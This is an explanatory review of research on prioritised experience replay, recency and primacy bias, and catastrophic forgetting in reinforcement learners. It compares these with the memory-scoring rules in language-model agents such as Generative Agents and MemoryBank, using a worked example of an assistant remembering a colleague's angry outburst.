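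They tested both on simulated robots, using a learner called TD3. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid body, TD3 scored 6,438 on its own and 5,629 with PER, but 7,856 with LAP and 8,266 with PAL. LAP and PAL did not differ meaningfully on any of the five robot tasks, so choosing what to replay apparently contributed little, and the improvement came from the changed loss. Choosing did matter on Atari, where LAP beat PER in nine of ten games, with a median gain of 25%, while PAL did worse than PER in six. Some Atari games, like the Cliffwalk, have rare or long-delayed rewards, and prioritising surprising experiences should help most in those conditions.

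### Why surprise is an imperfect guide

A large error can mean that the learner has something to learn, or that the outcome is random. Suppose an action pays 0 or 10 with equal chances. The correct value is 5, but a learner with that estimate still has an error of 5 every time, so PER keeps giving the transition a high priority. The full correction would keep the resulting estimate right on average, but the learner would still waste replay draws on the gamble.

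Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, compare this with the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent that seeks novelty gets stuck in front of a screen of static. They built a task with five options that all had an average reward of 2, but with noise whose standard deviation ranged from 0.1 to 2.1. Even once the estimates are right, the noisiest option produces errors about 21 times as large as the least noisy one. PER sampled the noisy options too often and learned the averages less accurately than methods that track what remains to be learned. In a maze with random rewards near the start and a large fixed reward at the end, PER again concentrated on the noisy rewards, though it still learned faster than uniform replay.

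*Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats the complaint, warning that PER can keep sampling unlearnable transitions until the learner fails at its task. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) adds that the problem can arise without randomness in the world. In tasks with continuous movements and many inputs, slight changes in an action or observation can make value estimates jump, so even well-learned transitions can show large errors.

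Noise may not be the main problem, though. In *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024) tested a version of PER that uses a learned estimate of the *expected* TD error, which averages out random variation. It handled noisy rewards better than a basic form of PER and was steadier on a task with rare, heavily penalised falls from a cliff. But like every other form of PER they tried, it did not consistently beat uniform replay on control tasks. They suspect the cause is how neural networks generalise. If the learner keeps replaying one rewarding step, the network also raises its estimates for neighbouring states, sometimes far too much. These overestimates produce new TD errors, so PER replays the affected steps more often.

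Stored priorities also go out of date. A learner that stores a million transitions and replays 32 at a time will have old priorities for almost all of them. Priorities that are too low should do more harm than those that are too high. The learner soon replays a transition whose priority is too high and corrects the number, but it may delete one whose priority is too low before replaying it again, even if that transition has since become informative. The hot stove effect has the same asymmetry, with underestimates surviving because nobody goes back to check. Schaul and colleagues suggested a bonus that grows with the time since a transition's last replay. However, Panahi and colleagues found that recalculating every priority as often as every ten steps in a 50-state chain helped slightly with a simple table of values and not at all with neural networks. Out-of-date priorities were therefore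 not what limited PER's performance, at least on that small task.

Prioritised replay has a different problem in *actor-critic* methods, which train one network, the critic, to estimate values and another, the actor, to choose actions with high estimated values. Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues (2022), in *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay*, point out that a large TD error means the critic is wrong about the present state or the next one. The critic should train on such transitions, but the actor should not, because it would be learning from wrong estimates. They prove that the actor's updates can then diverge from the ones that correct values would give. Their method trains the critic on transitions with large errors and the actor on transitions with small ones. It also trains both networks on some uniformly sampled transitions, because actor-critic theory requires them to share some experience.

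This competes with Fujimoto and colleagues' explanation that PER fails on simulated robots because of the loss. LAP partly supports the loss explanation, since it beat plain TD3 on the humanoid while still training the actor on large errors. But Saglam and colleagues' method, which includes the LAP correction, did better than LAP alone, so both problems are probably real.

### Replacing raw error with something better

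Several methods keep PER's sampling method and change only how the priority is calculated. An early example is *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (Sujit, Nath and colleagues, 2022). Many learners already keep an older copy of their network to make training stable. Sujit and colleagues set a transition's priority to the current network's loss minus the older copy's loss, or to zero if the result is negative. For the gamble that pays 0 or 10, both copies predict 5 and have the same loss, so the priority is close to zero. If the learner has forgotten something that the older copy still predicts well, the difference is large and the transition is replayed more often. The method beat PER on a combined score over four sets of benchmarks, including Atari, and took hardly any extra computing time.

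Carrasco-Davis and colleagues measure uncertainty directly. Their learner makes ten separate predictions, each trained on a random half of the experience. They estimate how much remains to be learned, E, from how much the predictions disagree and how far they are from the target. They estimate the noise, A, from the spread of outcomes that the predictions jointly expect. The priority is the information that one more look should provide:

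p = ½ × ln(1 + E/A)

If E is 1, a transition with a noise level of 1 gets a priority of 0.35, and one with a noise level of 100 gets 0.005. On 57 Atari games, this learner's median score was significantly higher than PER's. It also beat an otherwise identical learner that used TD error, so the improvement probably came from the priority. However, these results come from only three runs per game. The ten predictions increased the time per training step by about 12% on a graphics processor and 60% on an ordinary processor.

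Pleiss and colleagues ask whether the learner can trust the error at all. A TD error compares one estimate with another, and the estimate for the next state may itself be wrong. Near the end of an episode there is less left to estimate, and the final step has a target that comes straight from the environment. They therefore multiply each error by a reliability score:

reliability = 1 − (sum of later errors in the episode / sum of all errors in the episode)

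Suppose the steps of an episode have errors of 4, 1, 1 and 1. Three-sevenths of the total error comes after the first step, so that step's reliability is 4/7 and its priority falls from 4 to 2.29. If the step with an error of 4 came last instead, its reliability would be 1 and its priority would stay at 4. With all exponents set to 1, the learner would draw that step 47% of the time in the first case and 82% in the second, whereas PER would draw it 57% of the time in both.

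On three simple control tasks, with 20 runs each, this method reached the target score in 16.6% to 32.6% fewer steps than PER. On ten Atari games, it beat PER on eight and tied on two, with a median peak score 23% higher. The advantage rose to 35% when the learner could see only part of the game's state. The method requires episodes that end, and its proof assumes that errors in later steps account for most of the error in a target, which may not hold early in training.

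These results are hard to reconcile with Panahi and colleagues' finding that priorities don't help. Both teams tested agents on balancing a pole and swinging up a two-jointed arm. Pleiss and colleagues' figures imply that ordinary PER needed 10% to 13% fewer steps than uniform replay on these tasks, while Panahi and colleagues saw no clear benefit in 100 runs. One difference is that Panahi and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, whereas Pleiss and colleagues used the same settings for all. A method can look better than uniform replay just because the shared settings suit it.

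The benefit of prioritised replay also depends on how much replay the learner does. In *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?*, Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026) varied how many stored transitions a learner studied for each new one. Uneven sampling, including PER, helped most when this number was low, as it is when many simulations run in parallel and produce data faster than the learner can use it. With plenty of replay, a learner that samples uniformly studies the useful transitions anyway. They also found that PER slowed training noticeably, because the learner has to maintain its list of priorities. Recent methods for controlling simulated robots still often use uniform replay by default.

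### The correction that written notes lack

PER favours surprising transitions, and a designer can see how much more often the learner will draw a given transition, calculate the resulting bias and remove as much of it as they like with β. This depends on the number of transitions in the replay buffer and the probability with which each was drawn, both of which the buffer always has.

A written memory of the furious exchange usually comes with neither, since the language model generally sees only the text of the note. PER multiplies the update by the importance-sampling weight, so the discount is automatic. Even if the note included "this happened once in 201 exchanges", a language model would have to decide how far to discount the event.

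## Do reinforcement learners overweight their newest or their earliest experience?

Prioritised replay can only choose among transitions still in the buffer. The first-in, first-out rule, which removes the oldest transitions when the buffer is full, is therefore a form of recency weighting.

Before the buffer fills up, uniform replay instead favours the earliest experience. Suppose the assistant replays one randomly chosen exchange after each new one. By the 201st exchange, the first has had 201 chances of being drawn, at odds of 1 in 1, then 1 in 2, and so on down to 1 in 201, which add up to 5.9 expected replays. The furious exchange, which came 190th, has had only 12 chances at odds of about 1 in 195, or 0.06 expected replays. If it had come first, its expected number of replays would be nearly 100 times as high. With a buffer of 50, every exchange from the 50th onwards gets one expected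 replay before it disappears.

### How old should the stored data be?

Enlarging a replay buffer gives the agent more varied experience to learn from, but some of that experience comes from much older versions of the agent, which behaved differently. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) separated these two effects in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*. They measured a transition's age by the number of training updates since the agent collected it. In DQN's standard set-up, the oldest data is 250,000 updates old.

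They varied size and age separately on 14 Atari games, using Rainbow, a successor to DQN that includes PER. The table gives the median change in score compared with the standard set-up.

| Age of oldest data, in updates | 100,000 transitions | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | −74.9% | −77.4% | −54.6% |
| 2.5 million | −78.1% | −56.8% | +28.7% |
| 250,000 | −70.0% | 0 | +18.3% |
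| 25,000 | −31.9% | +16.9% | not run |

Agents with large buffers of young data generally did best. However, every agent made the same number of updates, so an agent had to play more to keep younger data in a buffer of the same size. In the middle column, the agent with the youngest data played ten times as much as the standard one, which may explain some of its advantage.

The drop from 28.7% to 18.3% in the last column comes from two games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are very rare. Agents that learned only from recent behaviour didn't seem to find those rewards. The benefit of a larger buffer also depends on the learner. Plain DQN gained nothing from a buffer ten times as large. Fedus and colleagues traced the difference between DQN and Rainbow to Rainbow's use of *n-step returns*, which add up several actual rewards before relying on an estimate of the rest.

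### Sampling recent data on purpose

Designers can also keep a large buffer and sample its newest part more often. Wang and Ross (2019), in *Boosting Soft Actor-Critic*, first tried shrinking the buffer of soft actor-critic (SAC), a common method for controlling simulated robots. On two of the robots, agents with a buffer of 100,000 transitions learned fastest for the first 750,000 steps. Their performance then levelled off, and agents with larger buffers overtook them. Wang and Ross suspected that the agents with the smaller buffer were forgetting how to act in situations no longer stored there.

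Their alternative, Emphasizing Recent Experience (ERE), keeps a million transitions but narrows the range it samples from during each round of training. In a round of *K* updates with a buffer of size *N*, update *k* samples evenly from the most recent c(k) transitions:

c(k) = N × η^(1000k/K)

A minimum stops the range from getting too small. With η at 0.996, the range shrinks from the whole buffer to the latest 135,000 or so transitions halfway through the round, and to about 18,000 at the end. The newest transition then gets about 10,000 times as many expected draws as the oldest.

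Over the first 1.5 million steps, ERE raised the average score on a four-legged robot called Ant from 2,775 to 4,327. Gains were smaller on most of the other robots and almost zero on Swimmer. PER reached 3,326 on Ant and did worse than plain SAC on two of the six robots. Part of ERE's benefit came from training on the newest data last, so that updates from old data didn't overwrite what the agent had just learned. Reversing the order removed much of the gain. Wang and Ross also raised η gradually to 1, which returned the agent to uniform sampling by the end. Without this increase, learning on Ant was faster at first but ended at about 5,500 instead of 6,000.

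Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, offer a reason why favouring recent data helps. If an agent keeps everything and samples evenly, the data from its *k*th round is 1/k of the total, so new experience has less and less effect on the network. They made the chance of sampling a transition fall steadily with its age, and scores rose by 13.7% to 30.1%. When they favoured old data instead, a simulated humanoid learned to run less well than with uniform sampling.

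### Forgetting as an extreme recency bias

A learner that trains only on its current task can lose the ability to do earlier ones. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, and it amounts to an extreme recency bias in the network's weights.

The effect is easiest to measure in image classifiers that learn a few new categories at a time. They tend to mistake old categories for new ones, an error known as *task-recency bias*. *New Insights on Relieving Task-Recency Bias for Online Class Incremental Learning* (2023) explains how this happens in the network's last layer, where each category has its own weights. Each training image raises the score of its own category and lowers the scores of all the others. Suppose the learner sees nine images of a new category for each image of an old one. If an image could equally be either, the learner will come to give the new category a 90% probability.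 That probability fits the recent training data but is too high if the two categories are equally common in the test.

Rehearsing old examples doesn't necessarily remove the bias towards recent categories. In the survey *Class-incremental learning* (2020), a network that rehearsed stored images from earlier tasks scored 40.9% and still clearly favoured recent categories. iCaRL avoids the skewed last layer by comparing each new image with the average of the stored examples in each category, which removed most of the bias and scored 43.5%. *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (2025) reports that freezing the last-layer weights of categories missing from the current task also removed much of the bias. Networks that seem to have forgotten a category may therefore still hold much of the information needed to recognise it.

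Findings on large pretrained models conflict. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when robot-control models learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning. Forgetting returned when any one of three conditions was removed: a large pretrained model, training on the model's own fresh behaviour, and a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. But *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found that vision-language models, which process images and text, forgot earlier reasoning tasks. A penalty for drifting from the model's earlier behaviour failed to prevent this and made new tasks harder to learn.

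### When the first experiences do lasting damage

Neural networks can also overfit early experiences in a way that damages later learning, which Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues call *primacy bias* in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They let a SAC agent controlling a four-legged robot collect 100 transitions, trained it on them 100,000 times, and then resumed normal training. The agent still had not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

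No one would train an agent that way in practice, but an agent trained with nine updates per step had a milder version of the problem and also performed poorly. When Nikishin and colleagues gave its buffer to an untrained network, the new agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. The first agent had therefore collected good enough data but couldn't learn from it.

Their remedy is to reinitialise some or all of the network at regular intervals while keeping the buffer. Resetting SAC's whole network every 200,000 steps raised its average score on a set of control tasks from 501 to 656. For DrQ, which learns from camera images, resetting the last three of seven layers raised the score from 569 to 762. On 26 Atari games, resetting only the last layer of the SPR agent raised its score from 0.38 to 0.48. SPR already used PER, so replaying surprising transitions hadn't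 solved the problem. Resets helped most when agents trained heavily on each piece of data, more than doubling SAC's performance at 32 updates per step.

Performance collapses briefly after each reset, which could be unacceptable for an agent in real use. The agent needs its buffer to recover, and emptying the buffer at each reset did serious harm. DrQ's buffer held only the latest 100,000 transitions, so its earliest experience was already gone by the first reset at 200,000 steps. Resets still helped, which suggests that an agent can keep only recent data and still have a primacy bias in its weights.

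Researchers disagree about the cause. Hussing and colleagues argued in 2024 that the main problem is value estimates that spiral upwards early in training, when the agent has tried few actions, rather than overfitting. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, found these runaway estimates after adding strong noise to the robot's observations in the four-legged running task that Nikishin and colleagues used for their first experiment. They found none on a humanoid walking task, although the network's ability to learn also dropped early in training there. They conclude that keeping value estimates stable matters more than preventing overfitting to early samples. A reset removes both problems, so the success of resets doesn't show which one is the cause.

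Other work describes a broader *loss of plasticity*, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of successive tasks, each to tell two kinds of image apart. The tasks didn't get harder, but the networks went from up to 88% accuracy on early tasks to doing little or no better than a linear model by the 2,000th. In a separate test, a simulated ant improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, and after 20 million it failed in every episode. Continually reinitialising a tiny fraction of little-used units largely prevented the decline. In a network that has lost plasticity, early experiences may keep their influence simply because later ones can no longer change much.

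A language model's pretraining can serve as its early experience. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a small test case by pretraining a network on handwritten digits, some much more common than others, and then training it with reinforcement learning. The network showed primacy bias, in that it took longer to learn the rare digits the more lopsided its pretraining had been. Concentrating on rare digits initially raised the share of images it could get right within several attempts, then lowered it as the network forgot the common digits.

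The start of later training can matter too. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) repeated the heavy-training experiment with a language model and found that overfitting to one early batch harmed the model's performance in mathematics, even after it had trained on all the data. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) found primacy bias in models of up to a billion parameters, but less in larger ones. It proposes mixing some later data into the early stages of training.

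### Why a competent agent repeats its disasters

An agent that learns to avoid a disaster stops collecting examples of it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) point out in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that the old examples then drop out of the replay buffer, and the network's estimates can drift until the agent makes the same mistake again. A very large penalty doesn't help once the examples are gone. Even if the agent keeps all its experience, disasters make up an ever smaller share of its training data.

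They demonstrated this with a toy problem called Adventure Seeker, in which a player on a hill earns more by standing higher but dies by going over the edge. DQN quickly learned to stay safe. With further training, it went back to always moving uphill and died again.

The hot stove effect described earlier has the opposite result, because avoidance preserves a bad impression. The results differ because an estimate stored in a table stays the same until the agent updates it, while an estimate stored in a neural network can change when the agent updates its estimates for other situations.

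Lipton and colleagues' remedy is a second network, the *fear model*, which estimates the probability *F* that a state will lead to disaster within a set number of steps. It has its own permanent store of states that came shortly before disasters, and draws half of its training examples from there and half from safe states. The main learner then aims for a lower value in dangerous places:

adjusted target = usual target − λ × F(next state)

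The *fear factor* λ sets the size of the penalty. On Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. On three Atari games, these agents all earned more reward than DQN, though on Seaquest they died about as often. Replaying disasters more often did not help on the toy problems. The agent seems to have needed a penalty in the states that lead up to a disaster.

The method only works if someone can label disasters, and the agent must experience some before it can learn to avoid them. The warning also has to come early enough for the agent to act. On a pole-balancing task, a model that predicted disasters only five steps ahead often gave its warning too late to save the pole, so Lipton and colleagues extended the range to 20 steps.

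Sampling dangerous and safe states equally also exaggerates the risk. If 1% of an agent's experience is dangerous, a well-fitted fear model will score a state of average risk at 50% instead of 1%. Lipton and colleagues prove that a fear model reduces reward only slightly if the best policy rarely goes near danger. With rewards between 0 and 1, a perfectly accurate fear model reduces reward per step by at most λ times the share of time that policy spends in the danger zone. If λ is 0.5 and that share is 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. The guarantee is much weaker for a job that requires working close to danger, such as sending reports to clients.

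### Why old surprises mislead a fast-changing model

Language models trained by reinforcement learning often use each episode for one update and then discard it, which is about as strong a recency rule as possible. Discarding episodes is also expensive when each one involves many web searches or tool calls. Replaying old episodes would save money, but a model's behaviour can change a lot in a few updates, so an episode that was informative when the model produced it may involve choices the model would no longer make.

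*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* therefore reduces each episode's priority as it ages:

priority = |reward| × e^(−Δ/τ)

Here Δ is the number of updates since the model produced the episode, and τ sets how fast the priority fades. The full formula also has a tiny constant, as in PER. At the default τ of 500, the priority halves about every 347 updates. After about 550 updates, an episode with a reward of 3 has a lower priority than a new one with a reward of 1.

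The exponential form comes from an estimate of how much old data is worth. If *D* measures how far the model's behaviour has moved since it produced *n* episodes, those episodes are worth at most n × e^(−D) fresh ones. At D = 3, that is 5% of the original number. The formula assumes that *D* grows steadily with each update.

The method, FreshPER, had the best peak score on all seven main tasks, with models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Five of the tasks appear here.

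| Task | No replay | Priorities without ageing | FreshPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions with a search engine | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle (scores from −1 to 3) | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| FrozenLake, navigation from images | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| GeoQA, geometry from diagrams | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

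Without ageing, prioritised replay did worse than no replay on all seven tasks. But these priorities depended on the reward, which never changes, whereas Schaul and colleagues' PER recalculates a transition's priority after each replay. The comparison may therefore understate how well ordinary PER works. The best τ also varies by task. On Sokoban, a τ of 1,500 failed completely, while a text version of FrozenLake did best at 1,000. Replay gave little or no benefit on tasks that the model could already do or learned quickly.

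Reinforcement learners tend to overweight new experience when they have small buffers or none, or when they train on one task after another, and early experience when they train heavily on the first data they collect. If the assistant had a buffer of 50 exchanges, the furious one would be gone by the 240th. If the furious exchange had come first and the assistant had trained on it thousands of times, it could still affect the assistant's behavior after the record was gone.

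## How do language-model agents score their memories?

A written note affects an agent's behaviour only if it is retrieved into the context, so the rule that ranks notes plays the same role as sampling from a replay buffer. The best-known rule comes from *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which describes a simulated town where a language model plays 25 characters. Most retrieval-based memory systems still use this rule, according to a comparison in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026).

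Each character has a *memory stream*, a plain-English list of everything it has perceived. An entry might describe an empty refrigerator or a conversation about planning a party. The software records when each entry was created and last retrieved.

The whole memory stream would not fit into the model's context, and would distract the model even if it did. Summarising the stream also worked badly. When the model saw a summary of all the experiences of Isabella, a simulated café worker, and was asked what she was passionate about, it gave a bland answer about collaborations and cleanliness. With a few well-chosen memories instead, Isabella talked about making people feel welcome and planning events like the Valentine's Day party.

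### Recency, importance and relevance

To choose those memories, the software gives each entry three scores.

*Recency* starts at 1 and falls by half a percent for every hour of game time since the character last retrieved the memory:

recency = 0.995^hours

At that rate it halves about every 138 hours, or just under six days, and falls to 3% after a month. The decay starts from the last retrieval, which may be much later than the event.

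*Importance* is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the software creates the memory. Following its prompt, the model rates the memory's "likely poignancy" on a scale from "purely mundane" events, such as brushing teeth, to "extremely poignant" ones, such as a break-up. It gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking a crush out an 8.

Rating memories by poignancy makes sense in a simulation of human life, but it is the wrong measure for an office assistant. An instruction never to send unfinished drafts to clients would score low, while a colleague's fury when the assistant sends one would score high. The model also rates each memory only once, so the outburst would keep its score of 9 even after a thousand friendly exchanges.

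*Relevance* is the similarity between the embedding of the memory and the embedding of the present situation.

Importance runs up to 10 and the other scores only to about 1, so adding them directly would let importance dominate. Park and colleagues therefore put each score on a scale from 0 to 1, a step called *min-max scaling*:

scaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

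The lowest and highest scores come from the memories under comparison. The software then multiplies each scaled score by a weight and adds up the results:

total = w₁ × recency + w₂ × importance + w₃ × relevance

Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. The software copies the top-ranked memories into the context until it runs out of room.

### Three memories and a question about Ana

Suppose a character is wondering whether to ask a colleague, Ana, for help, and has three memories. The fifth column gives each memory's total score. The last column shows what the totals would be if the character had retrieved the first memory an hour ago, perhaps because someone mentioned Ana.

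| Memory | Importance | Age in hours | Relevance | Total | Total if A was retrieved an hour ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Ana shouted | 9 | 240 | 0.6 | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| B: Ana helped | 4 | 2 | 0.7 | 2.37 | 1.38 |
| C: Breakfast | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The memory of Ana's help ranks highest at first. The shouting is the oldest memory, so it scores 0 for recency, with 1 for importance and 0.83 for relevance. The help scores 0.99, 0.38 and 1 on the same three measures. One retrieval reverses the order, although nothing new has happened between the character and Ana.

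Part of the change comes from the renewed clock, which raises the unscaled recency of the shouting from 0.30 to 0.995, as if Ana had shouted an hour ago. The rest comes from min-max scaling. All three clocks now read one or two hours, so the recency scores range only from 0.990 to 0.995. Scaling stretches that gap to a full point, so the help, whose clock reads just one hour more than the others, drops from 0.99 to 0.

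If the recency score were not scaled, the shouting would total 2.83 and the help 2.37. Resetting the shouting's recency clock is therefore enough to rank it first, and scaling roughly triples its lead.

The stretching of recency mostly disappears in a larger store. If the character also had a dull, irrelevant memory that it hadn't retrieved for 1,000 hours, that memory would set the bottom of the scale and the help would score 2.37 again. Restarting the clock at each retrieval still has an effect, however large the store is. If a character retrieves a memory once a week, the memory's recency before scaling never falls below 0.43, even years after the event. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) warns that a months-old summary can override fresh evidence because it "retrieves more strongly", and a clock that restarts with each retrieval is one way that can happen.

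When a generative agent retrieves a memory, it becomes more likely to retrieve that memory again, whether or not the memory was useful. In prioritised replay, by contrast, replaying a surprising transition usually makes the agent less likely to replay it again.

Min-max scaling can exaggerate importance even in a large store. Suppose the model rates the furious exchange 9 and the 200 ordinary ones 2. After scaling, the furious exchange gets 1 and all the others get 0. Recency can give an ordinary exchange an advantage of at most 1, so an ordinary exchange of equal relevance can at best tie with the furious one. The furious exchange would still get 1 after scaling if the model had rated it 3 instead of 9.

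Relevance can outweigh this advantage when the outburst has nothing to do with the task. But scaling affects relevance too, since the closest match in the store gets a full point even if it isn't very close.

### Do the weights really equal 1?

Sheverev and colleagues report that the code released with *Generative Agents* sets the weights for recency, relevance and importance all to 1, as originally described. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026), a study of memory in coding agents, uses weights of 0.5 for recency, 3 for relevance and 2 for importance, with a decay of 0.99 per step. It presents these settings as an adaptation of the formula, so they don't contradict the original description.

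Anyone who copies the formula should still check the weights in the code, because they can change which memory ranks first. With weights of 0.5, 3 and 2, the shouting scores 4.50 and the help 4.25, so the shouting would have ranked first from the start.

LangChain, a toolkit for building software on language models, has its own version of the generative agent's memory, which gives importance a default weight of only 0.15. *AURA* (2026), a design for agents that look for needs users haven't stated, weights recency at 0.3, importance at 0.4 and relevance at 0.3. It also divides the importance rating by 10 instead of comparing it with the rest of the store. A memory rated 3 therefore scores only 0.04 higher on importance than one rated 2, instead of up to a full point higher, and a memory rated 9 scores 0.28 higher than one rated 2.

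### When the agent stops to reflect

When an agent relies on retrieval alone, how often something happened can evidently mislead it as well. Park and colleagues asked a student character called Klaus whom he would most like to spend an hour with, and he chose Wolfgang, a neighbour in his dormitory whom he had met more often than anyone else, but only in passing.

The solution was reflection, in which the model writes general statements about a character's experience and adds them to the memory stream. With reflections, Klaus chose Maria, who shares his passion for research.

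A character reflects when the importance ratings of its latest events add up to more than 150. It takes 16 events with a rating of 10 to reach that total, or 76 with a rating of 2. In practice the characters reflected two or three times a day. The process has four steps:

1. The software shows the model the 100 most recent records and asks for the three "most salient" high-level questions that they can answer.
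2. It uses each question as a query and retrieves memories with the usual score.
3. It asks the model for five insights, each with the numbers of the records that support it.
4. It saves each insight in the memory stream, with pointers to those records.

Reflections are memories too, so later reflections can build on them. For example, Klaus's memories of reading and writing led to a statement that he was dedicated to his research, which could then support broader statements about him.

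Recency and salience both affect reflection twice. They first affect the choice of questions, because the model receives only the latest records and picks what stands out. They then affect which memories the software retrieves as evidence, because the retrieval score is higher for recent and important ones. The finished reflection enters the stream as a recent memory with its own importance rating, and the memories behind it count as recent again because they have just been retrieved.

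If each ordinary exchange had a rating of 2 and the count restarted after each reflection, an assistant with this design would reflect after the 76th and 152nd exchanges. A rating of 9 for the furious 190th exchange would move the third reflection from the 228th exchange to the 224th. The outburst thus hardly changes when the assistant reflects, but it may well change the subject. Although it is only one of the 100 records shown, a model prompted for the most salient questions is likely to produce one about why the colleague was so angry.

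A run of important events has a much larger effect. If every event were rated 10, the agent would reflect after every 16 events, and each event would be among the latest 100 for about six consecutive reflections. If every event were rated 2, each would get only one or two chances to prompt a question.

The pointers offer some protection. If the assistant concluded that its colleague was quick to anger, anyone who checked the pointers could see that this conclusion rested on one record out of 201. If a later reflection cited only that conclusion, they would have to follow the pointers back another step to see this.

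### Believable answers

Park and colleagues tested the design by interviewing the characters after two days of game time. The questions covered the characters' lives, memories and plans, how they would react to events such as a burning breakfast, and what they thought of people they had met. Each of a hundred human judges watched a replay of one character's life and could read that character's memories, then ranked five sets of answers by how believable they were. Higher ratings mean that a version won more of these comparisons.

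| Source of the answers | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Human crowdworkers playing the character | 22.95 |
| No memories, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with no memory. The crowdworkers' rating was meant as a basic standard and doesn't represent the best that people could do.

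The experiment shows that memories and reflections made the characters more convincing, but not necessarily more accurate. Isabella correctly recalled that a neighbour was running for mayor, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Another character said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *The Wealth of Nations*, which is by the economist of the same name. The judges could have looked up what really happened, but they were asked to rank believability.

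None of the versions removed recency or importance from the retrieval score, so the results don't show whether either one helped. The score did miss things. For example, a character called Tom remembered planning to discuss the election at Isabella's party, but not whether there would be a party.

*Measure Before You Manage* reports a small test on coding tasks, where facts matter. Across eight tasks, agents using its adapted score repeated tool calls about as often as agents that favoured the newest material, and rating importance took 285 extra requests to the model. The test can't rule out a benefit, because it had only one run per task and no valid check on whether the repairs worked.

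### What counts as important, and since when

Later systems often still score memories but define importance differently. Mesa-LLM's *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, part of a library for simulations, prompts the model to rate from 1 to 5 how much an event contributes to the task and to ignore tone. *Measure Before You Manage* uses a prompt about how relevant an item will be to the rest of the coding job. With either prompt, the rule about unfinished drafts could get a high rating even if it were stated calmly.

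Other designs give more weight to emotion. An exercise in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds a fourth term to the score, for how emotional a memory is, and multiplies it by 1.5 if the emotion is negative. *AURA* normally has a model rate importance, but uses keywords and emotional salience when no model is available.

*MOSAIC* (2025), a simulation of a social network, scores every memory by keywords. A memory starts with an importance of 0.5 and gains 0.1 for each match with a list that includes "love", "hate", "angry", "failed" and "friend". The software multiplies importance by a factor that starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 a day, and treats the memory as relevant while the result is at least 0.3. If unused, a memory with no keywords stays relevant for four days, and one recording that Ana was angry about a report that failed stays relevant for nearly six. Simple matching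 can't handle negation, so a note that Ana was *not* angry would also gain 0.1 for "angry".

Designers also disagree about the point from which to measure a memory's recency. Stanford University's *Assignment 1*, from a course taught by Joon Sung Park, the first author of *Generative Agents*, uses the time of last access. LangChain's time-weighted retriever does the same, and its documentation, in a copy on blob42.xyz, presents it as a feature that frequently used memories stay "fresh".

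Mesa-LLM instead measures recency from when the event happened, so retrieving a memory doesn't make it look new. However, its score has no relevance term yet. Of Ana's three memories, the ten-day-old shouting and this morning's breakfast would tie at 1. *Towards the "Digital Me"* (2025) combines two clocks, one that starts at the event and a faster one that starts at the last recall. Mentioning the shouting would then briefly raise its score, but its age would still count.

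An access clock can also go wrong when software restarts it without a request from the agent. *Measure Before You Manage* found that an earlier version of its software did this whenever it automatically included an item in the prompt, so the clock recorded what the software had shown the agent and gave little information about what the agent needed. In the adapted version, automatic inclusion no longer restarts the clock, but selection by the retrieval score still does.

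### Forgetting curves

Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, took their rule from the work of Hermann Ebbinghaus, a nineteenth-century psychologist who measured how quickly people forget. They built it for a companion chatbot, on the view that forgetting old, minor, rarely recalled things would make the chatbot seem more natural. The rule gives each memory a *retention*:

R = e^(−t/S)

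Here *t* is the time since the chatbot last used the memory, and *S* is the memory's strength, which starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to *S* and resets *t* to zero.

If *t* is in days, a memory in MemoryBank that is never recalled has a retention of 37% after one day and 5% after three. Three days after its latest recall, a memory has a retention of 22% if it has been recalled once and 61% if it has been recalled five times. In *Generative Agents*, recalling a memory resets its recency, but the memory then fades at the same speed as before. In MemoryBank, each recall also slows the fading, so a memory that is recalled often early on can become hard for the agent to forget.

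The chatbot forgets memories based on their retention but retrieves them based on their similarity to the conversation. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) describes a system that uses the same rule, with *t* in days, and deletes memories when their retention drops below a threshold. The paper's tests didn't simulate the passage of time, so they provide no evidence about whether such forgetting helps.

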